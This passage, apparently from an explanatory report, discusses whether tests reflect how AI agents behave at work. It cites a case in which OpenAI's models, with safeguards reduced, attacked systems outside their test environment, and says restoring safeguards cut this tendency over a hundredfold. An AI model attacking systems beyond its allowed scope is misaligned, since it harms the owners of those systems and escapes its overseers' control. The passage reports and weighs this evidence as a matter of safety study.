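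Finally, tests may be a poor guide to how agents behave at work. Fortune (2026) pointed out in July that OpenAI had removed or reduced safeguards that its commercial models normally have. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack systems outside the test could fall more than a hundredfold when it restored its usual instructions and software. This result is encouraging for businesses that use the commercial version. But OpenAI designed the experiment after the breach to measure one kind of misconduct, and a hundredfold reduction could still leave many incidents if companies run millions of agents.
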